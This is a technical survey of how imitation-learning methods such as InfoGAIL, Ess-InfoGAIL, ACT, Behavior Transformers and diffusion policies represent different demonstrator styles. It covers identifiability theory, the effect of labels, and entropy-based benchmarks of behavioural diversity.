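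The ambiguity returns when the codes are meant to describe traits. Suppose two binary codes, $c_1$ and $c_2$, represent four kinds of overtaking, which differ in side (left or right) and speed (fast or slow). There are 24 ways to assign the four code combinations to the four behaviours, and each code controls a single trait in only eight of them. In one of the others, $c_1$ sets the side, and $c_2$ is 1 for left-fast and right-slow. The codes are still independent and evenly distributed, but changing $c_1$ alone can turn a fast left-hand pass into a slow right-hand one.

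The experiment applies less securely to imitation learning than the theorem does. It tested one family of models on still images, with no actions or simulator, so we can't draw definite conclusions about InfoGAIL from its percentages. Because the seed mattered in the experiment, it is still worth training a method several times and comparing the codes. Calculating the AMI between two runs allows this comparison without labels. In the four-behaviour example, the AMI between two runs with perfect scores could be 0. High agreement would be encouraging, although it could also come from a bias in the network that all the runs share.

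### What makes a code identifiable

A model is identifiable if the data can come from only one setting of its parameters. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the parameters and *x* for the data,

$$p_\theta(x)=p_{\theta'}(x)\;\Rightarrow\;\theta=\theta'$$

In practice researchers accept a weaker version, where the two settings may differ in harmless ways such as the order of the codes. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) showed that models with continuous codes fail this weaker version whenever the distribution of the code doesn't depend on anything observed. InfoGAIL's $p(c)$ doesn't depend on anything observed either.

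Their remedy is an auxiliary variable *u*, which is something recorded alongside the data, such as a class label or the time. The parts of the code must be independent once *u* is known, with distributions that change with *u*:

$$p(z\mid u)=\prod_i p(z_i\mid u)$$

To see why this helps, let *u* be the type of road in the driving example. In town, speed preference $z_1$ and position preference $z_2$ both have a variance of 1. On the motorway, people differ more in speed, so the variance of $z_1$ rises to 4. The rotated codes $z_1'$ and $z_2'$ are still independent in town, but on the motorway they have a correlation of 0.6. This violates the independence assumption, so the learner can reject the rotated codes.

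Suppose instead that people drive faster on the motorway, so that only the average of $z_1$ changes. The rotated codes are still independent on both roads, so the learner can't reject them. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that this exception holds for Gaussian codes in general.

Ruling out every alternative, including curved ones, requires more variety in *u*. If the code has *n* parts and *k* quantities describe the distribution of each, the proof requires $nk+1$ values of *u* that change these quantities in sufficiently different ways. Two preferences whose averages and variances both vary would require five types of road. Different codes must also produce different data, and *u* may affect the data only through the code. Under these and some technical conditions, a learner with unlimited data recovers the true code, except that the parts may be in a different order and each may be rescaled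 separately, possibly nonlinearly.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with five hidden factors and 40 values of *u*. The average correlation between true and recovered factors was above 0.95, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover them. The data came from the kind of model the theorem assumes, so the result confirms the theory but doesn't show how often real data meets its assumptions.

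The theorem also does not cover discrete observations, such as recordings of button presses. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that it did, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. The theorem's guarantee holds only as the amount of data tends to infinity. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that results of this kind give no guidance on how much data is enough, so it cannot be used to judge whether Li and colleagues' 80 recordings of each manoeuvre were sufficient.

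**Time.** Time is available as a candidate for *u* in every demonstration. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) allow *u* to be the time index or the history of the series. They train a classifier to distinguish real pairs of data and *u* from pairs in which *u* has been shuffled. Time is more useful for codes that change during a recording, such as subtasks, than for a driver's style. If the style stays fixed for the whole drive, the time within the drive adds no information about it.

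*Hierarchical Action Learning for Weakly-Supervised Action Segmentation* (2026) uses temporal structure to identify a person's current action in video. Under conditions that include each action influencing at least two lower-level visual variables, the recovered variable depends only on the true action, though it may encode the action in a different form.

A classifier can also succeed without finding the hidden factors. Khemakhem and colleagues constructed data in which a single observed variable was enough to identify the time segment. An older method, trained to classify segments, became very accurate but did not recover the factors. Their own method avoided this shortcut because it has to model all the data. High accuracy for *Q* likewise did not prove that the codes were meaningful.

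One can also assume sparsity, meaning that each part of the code affects only a few things. In the driving example, if speed preference affects only the pedals and position preference only the steering, there are two links between codes and controls. The rotated codes have four, because each affects both controls. A penalty on the number of links therefore favours the original pair. *World Action Verifier* (2026) uses a form of this assumption, called mechanism sparsity, to identify hidden variables up to their order and a rescaling of each. The assumption is less convincing for a trait such as impatience, which probably affects both controls.

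*On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) analyses methods that learn codes for actions from video without recorded actions. An encoder assigns a code to each pair of successive frames, and a second network predicts the later frame from the earlier one and the code. The code here stands for an action rather than a style, but its meaning can still change between states, so that code 1 may mean "left" in one state and "right" in another. The grouping by neither direction nor speed has the same defect, since its code 1 means left at high speed and right at low speed.

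Lachapelle proves that this cannot happen if the states in which the expert takes a given action form one connected region. Training penalises uncertainty about the code, so at the optimum each code has a probability of either 0 or 1. The encoder is continuous, so these probabilities can't jump between 0 and 1 within a connected region, and each action keeps the same code throughout its region. If any two actions also share at least one state, they must have different codes. Otherwise the second network would predict the same next frame for both actions in that state, although the real frames differ. The proof requires at least as many codes as actions.

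The same reasoning suggests that demonstrations at intermediate speeds would help in the overtaking example. It has only fast and slow drives, so continuity gives no reason for fast and slow passes on the same side to share a code. If people overtook at every speed from slow to fast, all left-hand passes would form one connected set and all right-hand passes another, and a continuous, completely certain encoder would have to separate them by side. In practice, this preference for separating by side may be weak, because an encoder that switched codes steeply at a medium speed would be uncertain about only a few drives and would lose very little information.

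The encoder is assumed to be continuous, so the network's architecture matters here too. Lachapelle conjectures that encoders limited to hard, discrete choices could still change a code's meaning from place to place. The expert must also take different actions in the same state. Otherwise, the second network can predict the next frame without any code, and the encoder can give every action the same code.

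His proof also assumes that the current frame and the action fully determine the next frame, but in real video other things move as well. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified linear model of these methods and connects it to principal component analysis. If passing traffic changes the picture more than the driver does, a code may describe the traffic. Learned codes can also combine physical controls that receive different rewards, as *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) reports.

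**Differences between people.** Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, uses the demonstrator's identity as the auxiliary variable. The recordings again lack actions, but each one names the person who made it. For demonstrator *e*, the probability of the next observation $o'$ after observation *o* is

$$p(o'\mid o,e)=\sum_a p(o'\mid o,a)\,\pi_e(a\mid o)$$

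The effects of the actions, $p(o'\mid o,a)$, are the same for everyone, while the policies $\pi_e$ differ. Schur's example is a video of a television changing channels. With a single viewer, nobody can tell whether the viewer is using a remote control or the television is faulty. If the channel changes more often for some viewers than for others, and viewers can affect the television only through the remote control, the viewers must be causing at least some of the changes.

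One demonstrator is not enough to determine what a code means. Suppose two outcomes occur equally often. The demonstrator might be choosing equally often between two actions, each of which always produces its own outcome. Or the demonstrator might choose equally often between two actions that each produce their usual outcome only three-quarters of the time and the other outcome the rest of the time. Both accounts predict an even split, so the outcome frequencies cannot distinguish them.

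With several demonstrators, Schur chooses the account in which the actions' effects differ as little as the data allows. He proves that this recovers the true actions, up to renaming, if the number of actions is known and the demonstrators are diverse enough. The diversity requirement is strict, because it implies that for every action in every state, at least one demonstrator never takes that action there. Suppose the demonstrators are drivers who can only accelerate or brake. If the boldest accelerates 90 per cent of the time and the most cautious 20 per cent, the method would return those two mixtures of accelerating and braking as the actions.

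Schur gives no experiments, so it is unclear how well the method works when demonstrators fall short of this. The theorem also fails if identity affects the outcome in some other way. For example, if drivers use their own cars, a heavier car will respond differently to the same pedal, and the method would attribute the difference to the driver's choices.

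## What do assumptions about the number, frequency and labels of modes add?

Training InfoGAIL requires choosing how many values the code can take and how often each one occurs. A user who knows what some of the recordings show can also label them. Each of these choices adds information to the demonstrations and can help determine whether the code represents side, speed or neither, but any of them can also be wrong.

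### The number of codes

Hausman and colleagues compared two kinds of code on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. Each demonstration shows the arm moving to one of several targets, and the code has to determine which target the policy reaches. A discrete code had one value for each target. A continuous code could take any value from −1 to 1, so nobody had to specify the number of targets. The table shows how many targets the trained policy reached.

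| Code | Reward for recognisable codes | With two targets | With four targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | Yes | 2 | 4 |
| Continuous | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Either | No | 1 | 2 |

With four targets, the continuous code did no better than a policy trained without the code's reward. Hausman and colleagues attribute this to the greater difficulty of the task. The objective doesn't explain it, because reaching all four targets would reveal more about the code than reaching two. Leaving the number of modes open seems to make training harder, although the only evidence is a few plots of where the arm ended up.

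With too many codes, the policy can earn reward for variation that the demonstrator never showed. This is probably why the arm with two codes learned two routes to a single target. Suppose that the policy follows the expert's route under code 1 and a new route under code 2, and that the two routes share no state-action pairs. The GAIL part of the objective worsens by 0.43 nats, but the code now carries $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats of information. With the weight $\lambda_1$ at 1, this policy therefore has a better objective value than one that copies the expert under both codes, and it loses this advantage only when $\lambda_1$ falls below about 0.62.

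A model can split the expert's random variation between codes without penalty. If the expert's path wobbles by a centimetre either way, one code can cover the left half of that range and another the right half. Averaged over the two codes, the behaviour still matches the recordings, and the codes are recognisable, but the expert never chose between the two halves.

Hausman and colleagues present the two routes as a useful ability to do a task in different ways. That ability could help a robot whose usual route is blocked, but the second route is not evidence about the expert. They had also removed some of the expert's state-action pairs to help the codes separate, which may have left the discriminator with less evidence against a new route.

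Even the correct number may be hard to define. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) defines the number of modes separately for each state, as $K(s)$. On the road with two obstacles, $K$ is 2 just before each obstacle and 1 on the open road between them. There are two kinds of run if each driver passes both obstacles on the same side, but four if drivers choose afresh at each obstacle. The user therefore can't work out how many codes a whole run needs by counting the options in each state.

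### The frequency of each code

Suppose that 90 per cent of drivers pass on the right and 10 per cent on the left, and that the code has two equally likely values. If code 1 produces only right-hand passes, the share *x* of right-hand passes under code 2 has to satisfy

$$0.5\times1+0.5\times x=0.9$$

which gives $x=0.8$. To match the recordings, 80 per cent of code 2's drives must show the common behaviour too. The code then carries only 0.11 bits of information about the side. With code frequencies of 90 and 10 per cent it could carry 0.47 bits, which is all there is.

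As with the 80/20 split, the objective at $\lambda_1=1$ favours giving each side its own code. But the policy then passes on the left in half its drives, five times as often as people do.

The algorithm may do better by ignoring the side. If half the passes on each side are fast and half are slow, a code for speed matches the recordings exactly and carries a full bit. Equally likely codes therefore favour whatever difference splits the recordings evenly, however little the user cares about it. The correct frequencies, 90 and 10 per cent, reverse this preference, because a policy that matches the recordings then gets 0.47 bits from coding the side and at most 0.11 bits from coding the speed. But any other group that makes up a tenth of the recordings would fit these frequencies just as well.

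### A few labelled recordings

*Ess-InfoGAIL* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) extends InfoGAIL to learn from a small set of labelled demonstrations and a larger unlabelled set in which some behaviours are rare.

The labels train the inference network *Q*. Leaving out constants, the new term is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}\big[\log Q(y\mid s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log Q(c\mid s,a)\big]$$

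where *y* is the label of a recorded state-action pair. In InfoGAIL, *Q* learns to recognise whatever the policy does with its codes, so any separation will do. Here the first part teaches *Q* what each label looks like in the recordings, and the second rewards the policy for behaviour that *Q* would give the matching label. The discriminator never receives a label, but it shares its early layers with *Q*, so the labels influence it indirectly. A second, continuous code has no labels and captures variation within each mode, such as the size of a circle.

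The method also learns how often to use each code. Drawing a discrete code is an abrupt choice, which makes it hard to calculate how a small change in its probability would affect the result. Fu and colleagues therefore use the Gumbel-Softmax distribution:

$$c_i=\frac{\exp\big((\ln p_i+g_i)/\kappa\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\ln p_j+g_j)/\kappa\big)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of code *i*, and $g_i$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. Picking the code with the largest $\ln p_i+g_i$ would select code *i* with probability $p_i$. The formula instead gives each code a weight. At a low temperature $\kappa$, nearly all the weight falls on one code, but the weights still change smoothly with $p_i$, so training can adjust the frequencies.

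The last addition uses the *N* unlabelled state-action pairs to train *Q*, through a term called regularised information maximisation:

$$-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}H\big(Q(c\mid s_n,a_n)\big)-D_{\text{KL}}\big(\bar Q\,\|\,p\big)-R$$

The first part rewards confident predictions. If it were the only part, *Q* could satisfy it by giving every pair the same code, as happened in Burn-InfoGAIL without its entropy term. The second part prevents this by keeping $\bar Q$, the average prediction, close to the learned frequencies *p*. If all the frequencies were equal, the second part would be the same as Burn-InfoGAIL's entropy term, up to a constant. *R* penalises large network weights.

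Fu and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm reaches for one of six targets, and in Pusher, it pushes an object to one of six places. The policy does not observe which target or place is the goal. In Walker-2D and Humanoid, the agent runs forwards, runs backwards or balances. The most common mode had 100 times as much unlabelled data as the rarest in every task except the circles task, where it had 20 times as much.

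The table gives each policy's score, which is the normalised mutual information (NMI) between the codes it was run with and the names a separate classifier gave the resulting behaviour. NMI is 1 for a perfect match, like AMI, but unlike AMI it is not corrected for chance. Elastic-InfoGAIL learns the code frequencies without labels, and ACGAIL uses a label for every demonstration.

| Task | Modes | Data labelled for Ess-InfoGAIL (%) | InfoGAIL | Elastic-InfoGAIL | ACGAIL | Ess-InfoGAIL |
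|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 4 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Reacher | 6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Pusher | 6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Walker-2D | 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Humanoid | 3 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Average | | | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

Learning the frequencies without labels gave no improvement on average. Removing the learned frequencies from Ess-InfoGAIL lowered its average by 0.04, and removing the information term lowered it by 0.05. Both reduced versions still beat InfoGAIL by about 0.17, so the labels probably account for most of the gain. This was not tested directly, because no version removed only the labels.

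### What the labels cost

Ess-InfoGAIL beat ACGAIL with at most a fiftieth of the labels. Fu and colleagues suggest this is because they took equal amounts of labelled data from each mode, whereas ACGAIL's labels had the same imbalance as the recordings. Balancing the labels was easy here because a different trained policy had produced each mode. With real recordings, somebody would have to find the rare examples first. On Reacher, each of the two rarest targets made up about 0.45 per cent of the unlabelled data, so a person drawing recordings at random would look through about 220, on average, to find one example of a particular rare target.

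A percentage also doesn't show how many recordings were labelled. On Reacher, 0.1 per cent of the data was two episodes per mode, so the 0.5 per cent in the main test should be about ten. With that amount, *Q* classified nearly 92 per cent of the data correctly. In Li and colleagues' overtaking data, ten labelled recordings for each side would be a quarter of the 80 recordings.

In a harder test on Reacher, the most common mode had 200 times as much data as the rarest, which left about two unlabelled episodes for each of the rarest modes. The NMI was still 0.63, compared with 0.70 when the ratio was 20. But these figures suggest the labelled set may have had more examples of the rarest modes than the unlabelled set.

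The method needs a preset number of modes and labelled examples of each one. Fu and colleagues acknowledge both requirements as limitations. A behaviour with no labelled examples therefore has no discrete code value of its own.

Fu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Diverse Natural Behaviors for Enhancing the Agility of Quadrupedal Robots*, used a similar method on motion capture of real dogs, with labels for less than 5 per cent of the data. The robot learned to walk, pace, trot, canter and jump on command. InfoGAIL tended to learn unwanted categories, such as treating a fast trot and a slow trot as different behaviours. Fu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to control which features a network learns. Unequal frequencies may also have contributed, since splitting a common gait by speed is one way to match codes that are assumed to be equally likely.

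This version estimates the code frequencies by averaging *Q*'s predictions on the unlabelled recordings. This is easier than learning them through the policy, but the estimates are only as accurate as *Q*'s predictions. The study is better evidence about natural behaviour than the simulated experts are, though gaits are easier to name than the differences between two careful drivers.

### Is it still unsupervised?

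A few labels can be very informative because they are only needed to distinguish between groupings that the unlabelled data already allows. The four kinds of overtaking could be split evenly into two groups in three ways. Two correct labels are enough to identify the grouping by side if they put a left-fast drive and a left-slow drive in the same group, because the other two groupings separate those drives.

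Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, found that a small number of labels also works for images. They trained more than 52,000 models on four datasets, with either 100 or 1,000 labelled images. Even 100 were enough to pick out good models from a set trained without labels, and using the labels in training worked better. Making 10 per cent of the labels random or reducing each factor to five coarse values did little harm. They recommend labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely, which would suit people who can tell "fast" from "slow" but can't give a speed.

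Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data alone cannot determine the true factors, but their impossibility theorem does not apply once the learner observes some of those factors. They also argue that inspecting trained models and keeping the one that seems most sensible is supervision, and that researchers should report it as such.

By that standard, Ess-InfoGAIL is semi-supervised, since labels helped it learn its codes. InfoGAIL is unsupervised in the sense that no recording had a label, but its success on Li and colleagues' recordings also depended on what the researchers already knew about the modes.

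### A label for every demonstration

*Triple-GAIL* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2020) starts from demonstrations that all have a skill label. It takes 150 trajectories of 13 seconds each from recorded traffic on a US highway and uses rules to label 50 as changing lane to the left, 50 as staying in lane and 50 as changing lane to the right. Each trajectory has one label throughout. After training, the method needs no labels because a third network, the selector, chooses the skill from the current state and the previous action.

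The discriminator scores combinations of state, action and label. It compares the recorded combinations with a blend of those from the policy and those from the selector. At the optimum,

$$\omega\,p_\pi(s,a,c)+(1-\omega)\,p_C(s,a,c)=p_E(s,a,c)$$

where $p_\pi$, $p_C$ and $p_E$ are the distributions from the policy, the selector and the experts, and $\omega$ is a weight between 0 and 1. As with GAIL and its codes, a correct average does not make each part correct. Fei and colleagues therefore also train the selector directly on the experts' labels and on the labels that the policy received.

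The selector chose the right skill 90.7 per cent of the time, or 69.6 per cent without direct training on the experts' labels. The lower figure still depends on labelled data, because the discriminator received every label.

The policy completed 80.9 per cent of its drives without a collision, compared with 73.9 per cent for plain GAIL. CGAIL, which also uses labels but keeps its selector fixed while the policy trains, completed only 65.5 per cent. Labels can therefore fail to help if the system picks the wrong skill at the wrong time. In a small strategy game, an expert strategy designed for one opponent won 95 per cent of its games against that opponent, while the strategy designed for a different opponent won 38 per cent against the same one. Fei and colleagues left InfoGAIL out of the comparison because somebody has to specify its codes, so these results don't show how much full labelling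 improves on InfoGAIL.

### Labels in words

Recent robot systems often use descriptions instead of numbered codes, and other models can write these descriptions. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) started with a robot dataset that had about 38,000 task labels, such as "put the carrot in the pot". Several models tracked the objects and the gripper through each video. Gemini, a Google model, then divided the recordings into 206,000 subtasks and wrote nearly two million commands for them, ranging from "reach for the carrot" to paths in pixel coordinates. During training, a randomly chosen command replaces each frame's usual task label. Most of these commands specify what the robot should do or where it should move, and few would capture a person's style.

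In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) focus more on style and skill. They expect naive training on data that varies in strategy and quality to average the modes together, so they describe how each recording was made. The description includes the episode's length (rounded to the nearest 500 time steps), a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in the segment. People supply the scores and mark the mistakes. A user can then ask for fast, high-quality work without mistakes, even though the training data includes slow attempts and failures.

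Ai and colleagues report that more diverse data improves the model when training includes details such as speed, quality and mistakes. But the researchers had already decided to record these differences. Neither of these systems recovers an unknown code from behaviour and then names it.

Labels from a model also depend on how one asks for them. *Vision-Language Grounded Task-Context-Aware Imitation Learning for Robotic Disassembly* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to label the subtasks in human demonstrations, instead of a rule based on the robot's hand position and gripper opening. The rule was cruder, but it always gave the same labels for the same recording. According to *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026), generated labels can vary substantially with the model, prompt template, decoding method and form of the input. That paper instead uses a controlled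 generator, which is less flexible but gives consistent labels when object positions are known.

As with the codes from two training runs, the AMI between the labels from two prompts would measure this variation. Even if the score is high, a person would need to check some labels against the recordings.

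## How do methods without a discriminator represent the same variation?

Unlike GAIL and its extensions, behavioural cloning needs no simulator, and *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* describes it as a dominant way of training robots to handle objects. Current cloned policies are much more flexible than the single Gaussian that steers into the obstacle. They usually predict a short sequence of future actions, called a chunk, and many can represent several options at once.

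If half the experts pass on the left and half on the right, a policy trained without a discriminator needs a way to represent both behaviors. It can use a continuous code, a choice among discrete clusters of actions, or the random noise from which it generates an action.

### A code that the decoder can ignore

Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, introduced ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), a widely used policy with a continuous code. ACT is a conditional variational autoencoder, which means that its decoder receives the current observation as well as the code. In training, the encoder takes the robot's joint positions and the next chunk of demonstrated actions, and turns them into a code *c* of 32 numbers. The decoder, which is the policy, takes the code, the joint positions and the camera images, and predicts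 the chunk. Training minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|a_i-\hat a_i\big|+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(c\mid a,o)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

where $a_i$ and $\hat a_i$ are the demonstrated and predicted values, *o* is the joint positions, and *n* is 1,400 for a chunk of 100 steps and 14 joints.

When the robot acts by itself, there is no demonstrated chunk to encode, so ACT drops the encoder and sets the code to zero, the average of the Gaussian prior. The same observation then always gives the same chunk, whereas drawing a random code would let the behaviour vary. If negative codes produced movements to the left and positive codes movements to the right, zero would lie on the boundary, and the decoder might produce either movement or something in between.

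Zhao and colleagues made this choice because they wanted precise movements from noisy human recordings. They call the code a "style variable" that accounts for differences between demonstrations during training, and they describe the autoencoder objective as essential for learning precise tasks from people. In their test on two simulated tasks, removing the encoder cut the average success rate of policies trained on human demonstrations from 35.3 to 2 per cent.

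Kang (2026), in *The Latent That Never Was*, repeated this test with the original code and did not find the drop. With the original images and ten pairs of training runs, success was 3.3 percentage points higher with the encoder (95 per cent confidence interval −7.0 to 13.6). This interval is consistent with a modest effect in either direction, but not with a gap of 33 points. The original paper doesn't give the training length, and Kang found that training length and the choice of saved model to evaluate could reverse the ranking. The policy without an encoder did not fall to 2 per cent success in any setting Kang tried.

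The weight β helps to explain why the encoder matters so little. Suppose that the best policy that ignores its code has a reconstruction error of $E_0$. It pays no penalty, so training can always fall back on it. At the minimum, a policy with error *E* and penalty *D* must therefore satisfy

$$E+\beta D\le E_0\quad\Rightarrow\quad D\le\frac{E_0-E}{\beta}\le\frac{E_0}{\beta}$$

*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* uses an argument of this kind to prove that a strong penalty forces the code to lose information about the modes. ACT's original training command sets β to 10, and the error in Kang's runs was about 0.09. With those values, the code can carry at most 0.009 nats, while separating two equally common options takes 0.69 nats. The limit is this low partly because ACT averages the error over all 1,400 values. If ACT summed the error instead, β would have to be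 14,000 for the penalty to be as strong relative to the error.

Lowering β did not help much. At weights from 0.001 to 10, the code made almost no difference to how well the decoder reproduced human demonstrations. Without any penalty, the code reduced the error by 84 per cent, but it summarised the next few movements rather than describing a style. When Kang tried to predict the timing, speed, smoothness and path length of whole demonstrations from this code, the best prediction explained 0.2 per cent of the variance. The code explained 61 per cent of the variance in average speed within the chunk being encoded.

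Kang also generated demonstrations with a known hidden choice: a coin flip decided whether one robot arm handed a cube to the other at a high or a low point. Without a penalty, the codes revealed the choice perfectly. Setting the codes to zero then made the error early in the demonstration 3.6 times as large, because the decoder relied on information it would not have when the robot acted alone. At a penalty weight of 0.00001, the code was also useful for reconstruction, but the policies succeeded less often than policies trained without an encoder.

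So a strong penalty leaves ACT's code with no information, while a weak one lets the decoder depend on a code that ACT sets to zero after training. *ACiT* (2026) also trains with such a code and then sets it to zero.

### Clusters of actions

Behavior Transformers (BeT) cluster the demonstrated actions with k-means before training. The policy predicts a probability for each cluster, picks one, and adds a small predicted offset to its centre to allow fine movements. For the experts who steer −1 or +1, two clusters would be centred at those values, and the policy would choose each half the time instead of averaging them. VQ-BeT, a later version, replaces k-means with a learned codebook.

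But a cluster is a type of action, and one strategy uses many types. In *Towards Diverse Behaviors*, a benchmark for such policies, Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024) gave BeT 64 clusters for a task with two strategies: pushing a box from the inside or from the outside. A cluster might mean "move slowly to the left", which could occur in both strategies, so a user can't request a push from the inside by choosing a single cluster. BeT also picks a new cluster at every step, so it can stick to a strategy only if the current state or its memory of recent observations shows which one it has begun.

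### Variation in the noise

A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and runs a network repeatedly to turn them into an action or a chunk of actions. In training, the algorithm adds noise to demonstrated actions and the network learns to predict that noise, so that the policy can remove noise when it acts. Different starting numbers can lead to different actions. For example, negative values might lead to steering left and positive ones to steering right.

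As the noise moves from values that steer left to values that steer right, the steering has to pass through the values in between. Suppose an obstacle blocks every steering value from −0.8 to 0.8, and the action can change by at most *L* for each unit of change in the noise. The noise values that steer into the obstacle then cover an interval at least $1.6/L$ wide. If left and right are equally likely, this interval lies around zero, where Gaussian noise is most common. At least 16 per cent of actions hit the obstacle with $L=4$, and about 4 per cent with $L=16$. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* proves more generally that a smooth map from noise to actions cannot give substantial probability to many well-separated modes.

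Diffusion policies can thus cover several modes if their transitions are sharp enough, but they don't show which noise produces which behaviour. They also draw new noise for every action or chunk, so the noise cannot keep the policy on one strategy for a whole run. The policy again depends on the state or on memory to continue the same strategy.

### Measuring coverage on human demonstrations

Jia and colleagues compared these approaches on D3IL, a set of simulated robot arm tasks with demonstrations by several people. Avoiding has four demonstrations of each of the 24 possible paths past six obstacles. Aligning, the task with the hollow box, has 1,000 demonstrations. Pushing has 2,000 demonstrations of moving two blocks to two targets, which people can do in four ways. In the other tasks, sorting and stacking blocks, people handle the blocks in different orders.

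Their measure is the entropy of the behaviours that a policy shows over many runs:

$$H=-\sum_{b}\pi(b)\,\log_{|B|}\pi(b)$$

where $\pi(b)$ is the share of runs with behaviour *b* and $|B|$ is the number of possible behaviours. With this base for the logarithm, the result is 0 if the policy always does the same thing and 1 if it uses every behaviour equally often. A policy could still get a high score by pushing from the inside whenever the box starts on the left and from the outside whenever it starts on the right, without ever having a choice. Jia and colleagues therefore compute the entropy separately for each starting position and average the results.

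The table shows success rates in per cent, followed by entropy, for policies that receive object positions directly. All figures are averages over six training runs.

| Policy | Avoiding | Aligning | Pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic transformer | 83.3 / 0 | 83.3 / 0 | 85.5 / 0 |
| ACT's autoencoder | 85.1 / 0.22 | 89.1 / 0.03 | 95.1 / 0.07 |
| BeT | 74.7 / 0.84 | 64.5 / 0.54 | 72.4 / 0.79 |
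| Diffusion, single actions | 92.7 / 0.90 | 83.9 / 0.66 | 84.7 / 0.86 |
| Diffusion, chunks | 89.9 / 0.86 | 84.9 / 0.75 | 92.0 / 0.86 |

On Avoiding, 24 raised to the power of the entropy is the number of equally common paths that would produce the same score. That number is about two for the autoencoder, 15 for BeT and 17 for diffusion with single actions. On Aligning, a policy that took the less common side once in 400 runs would get the same score as the autoencoder. The autoencoder's entropy there is above zero, so this version probably drew its code at random, but it still produced almost no variety.

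The diffusion policy that also predicts chunks has much higher entropy than the autoencoder, so chunking does not explain the difference. The autoencoder had the best success rates on Aligning and Pushing, so anyone who looked only at success would choose it despite its low entropy. BeT covers many behaviours but fails more often than the deterministic transformer on all three tasks. Diffusion comes closest to combining high success with varied behaviour.

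Entropy depends on more than the choice of method. Jia and colleagues normally had policies output velocities. When they switched to target positions, the entropy of one diffusion policy on Pushing fell from 0.87 to 0, a larger change than most of the differences between methods. Adding denoising steps mostly raised entropy. On the harder task of sorting six blocks, no policy that received object positions succeeded in more than 3 per cent of runs. Policies that used camera images succeeded in up to 75 per cent, but their entropy never passed 0.40.

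Entropy also has to be read together with success, since random movements can look varied. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) suggests that this is why a diffusion policy had competitive entropy for the third block in stacking, even though it rarely placed the first two. The paper's own method, MIMIC, achieved higher entropy and success than that policy on four D3IL environments. However, the comparison includes one version of MIMIC tuned for success and another tuned for entropy, so the best figures may come from different policies.

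A score of 1 is the right target only because the benchmark has equal numbers of demonstrations for each behaviour. If 90 per cent of people pushed from the outside, a policy that matched them would score 0.47, but so would one that pushed from the outside only 10 per cent of the time. Petitbois and colleagues therefore made versions of Avoiding and Aligning in which the behaviours have unequal frequencies, to test whether a policy reproduces those frequencies.

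Many other benchmarks cannot reveal these differences. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* examined standard robotic simulation benchmarks and found few situations in which the same observation called for several distinct actions. Deterministic policies remained competitive on these benchmarks. A diffusion policy's high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it has captured how people differ.

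### Finding codes in a trained policy's noise

Variety is more useful if somebody can choose among the behaviours. Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, add codes to a diffusion policy after it has learned from demonstrations. They freeze the policy and train a second network, the steering policy, to choose its input noise based on the current state and a code that stays fixed for the whole run. The steering policy is trained with InfoGAIL's reward for recognisable codes, which uses an inference network to guess the code from the states the robot visits. The method uses no discriminator because the frozen policy already tends to produce behaviour like the demonstrations, whatever noise it receives.

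In their simplest test, a point moves in a plane towards one of up to four goals. They trained separate diffusion policies on demonstrations with one, two and four goals and gave each policy four codes. The estimated information was 0.00, 0.58 and 1.06 nats, compared with 0, 0.69 and 1.39 nats for codes that identify the goal perfectly and nothing else. The result for one goal is reassuring because Hausman and colleagues' arm, given a single target, learned a second route that was not in the demonstrations. Here the codes could only select from what the frozen policy had learned, and with one goal there was no variation for them to separate.

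When reinforcement learning improves a policy, it often leaves only the behaviour that earns the most reward. Longhini and colleagues mainly want to preserve variety during this step. They first train the codes alone and then add the task reward. In the test below, they moved the four goals away from their positions in the demonstrations and varied the number of codes. One method learned small corrections to the frozen policy's actions, and the other changed the diffusion policy's weights. The figures are the average number of goals, out of four, that each policy reached reliably.

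| Codes | Small corrections | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

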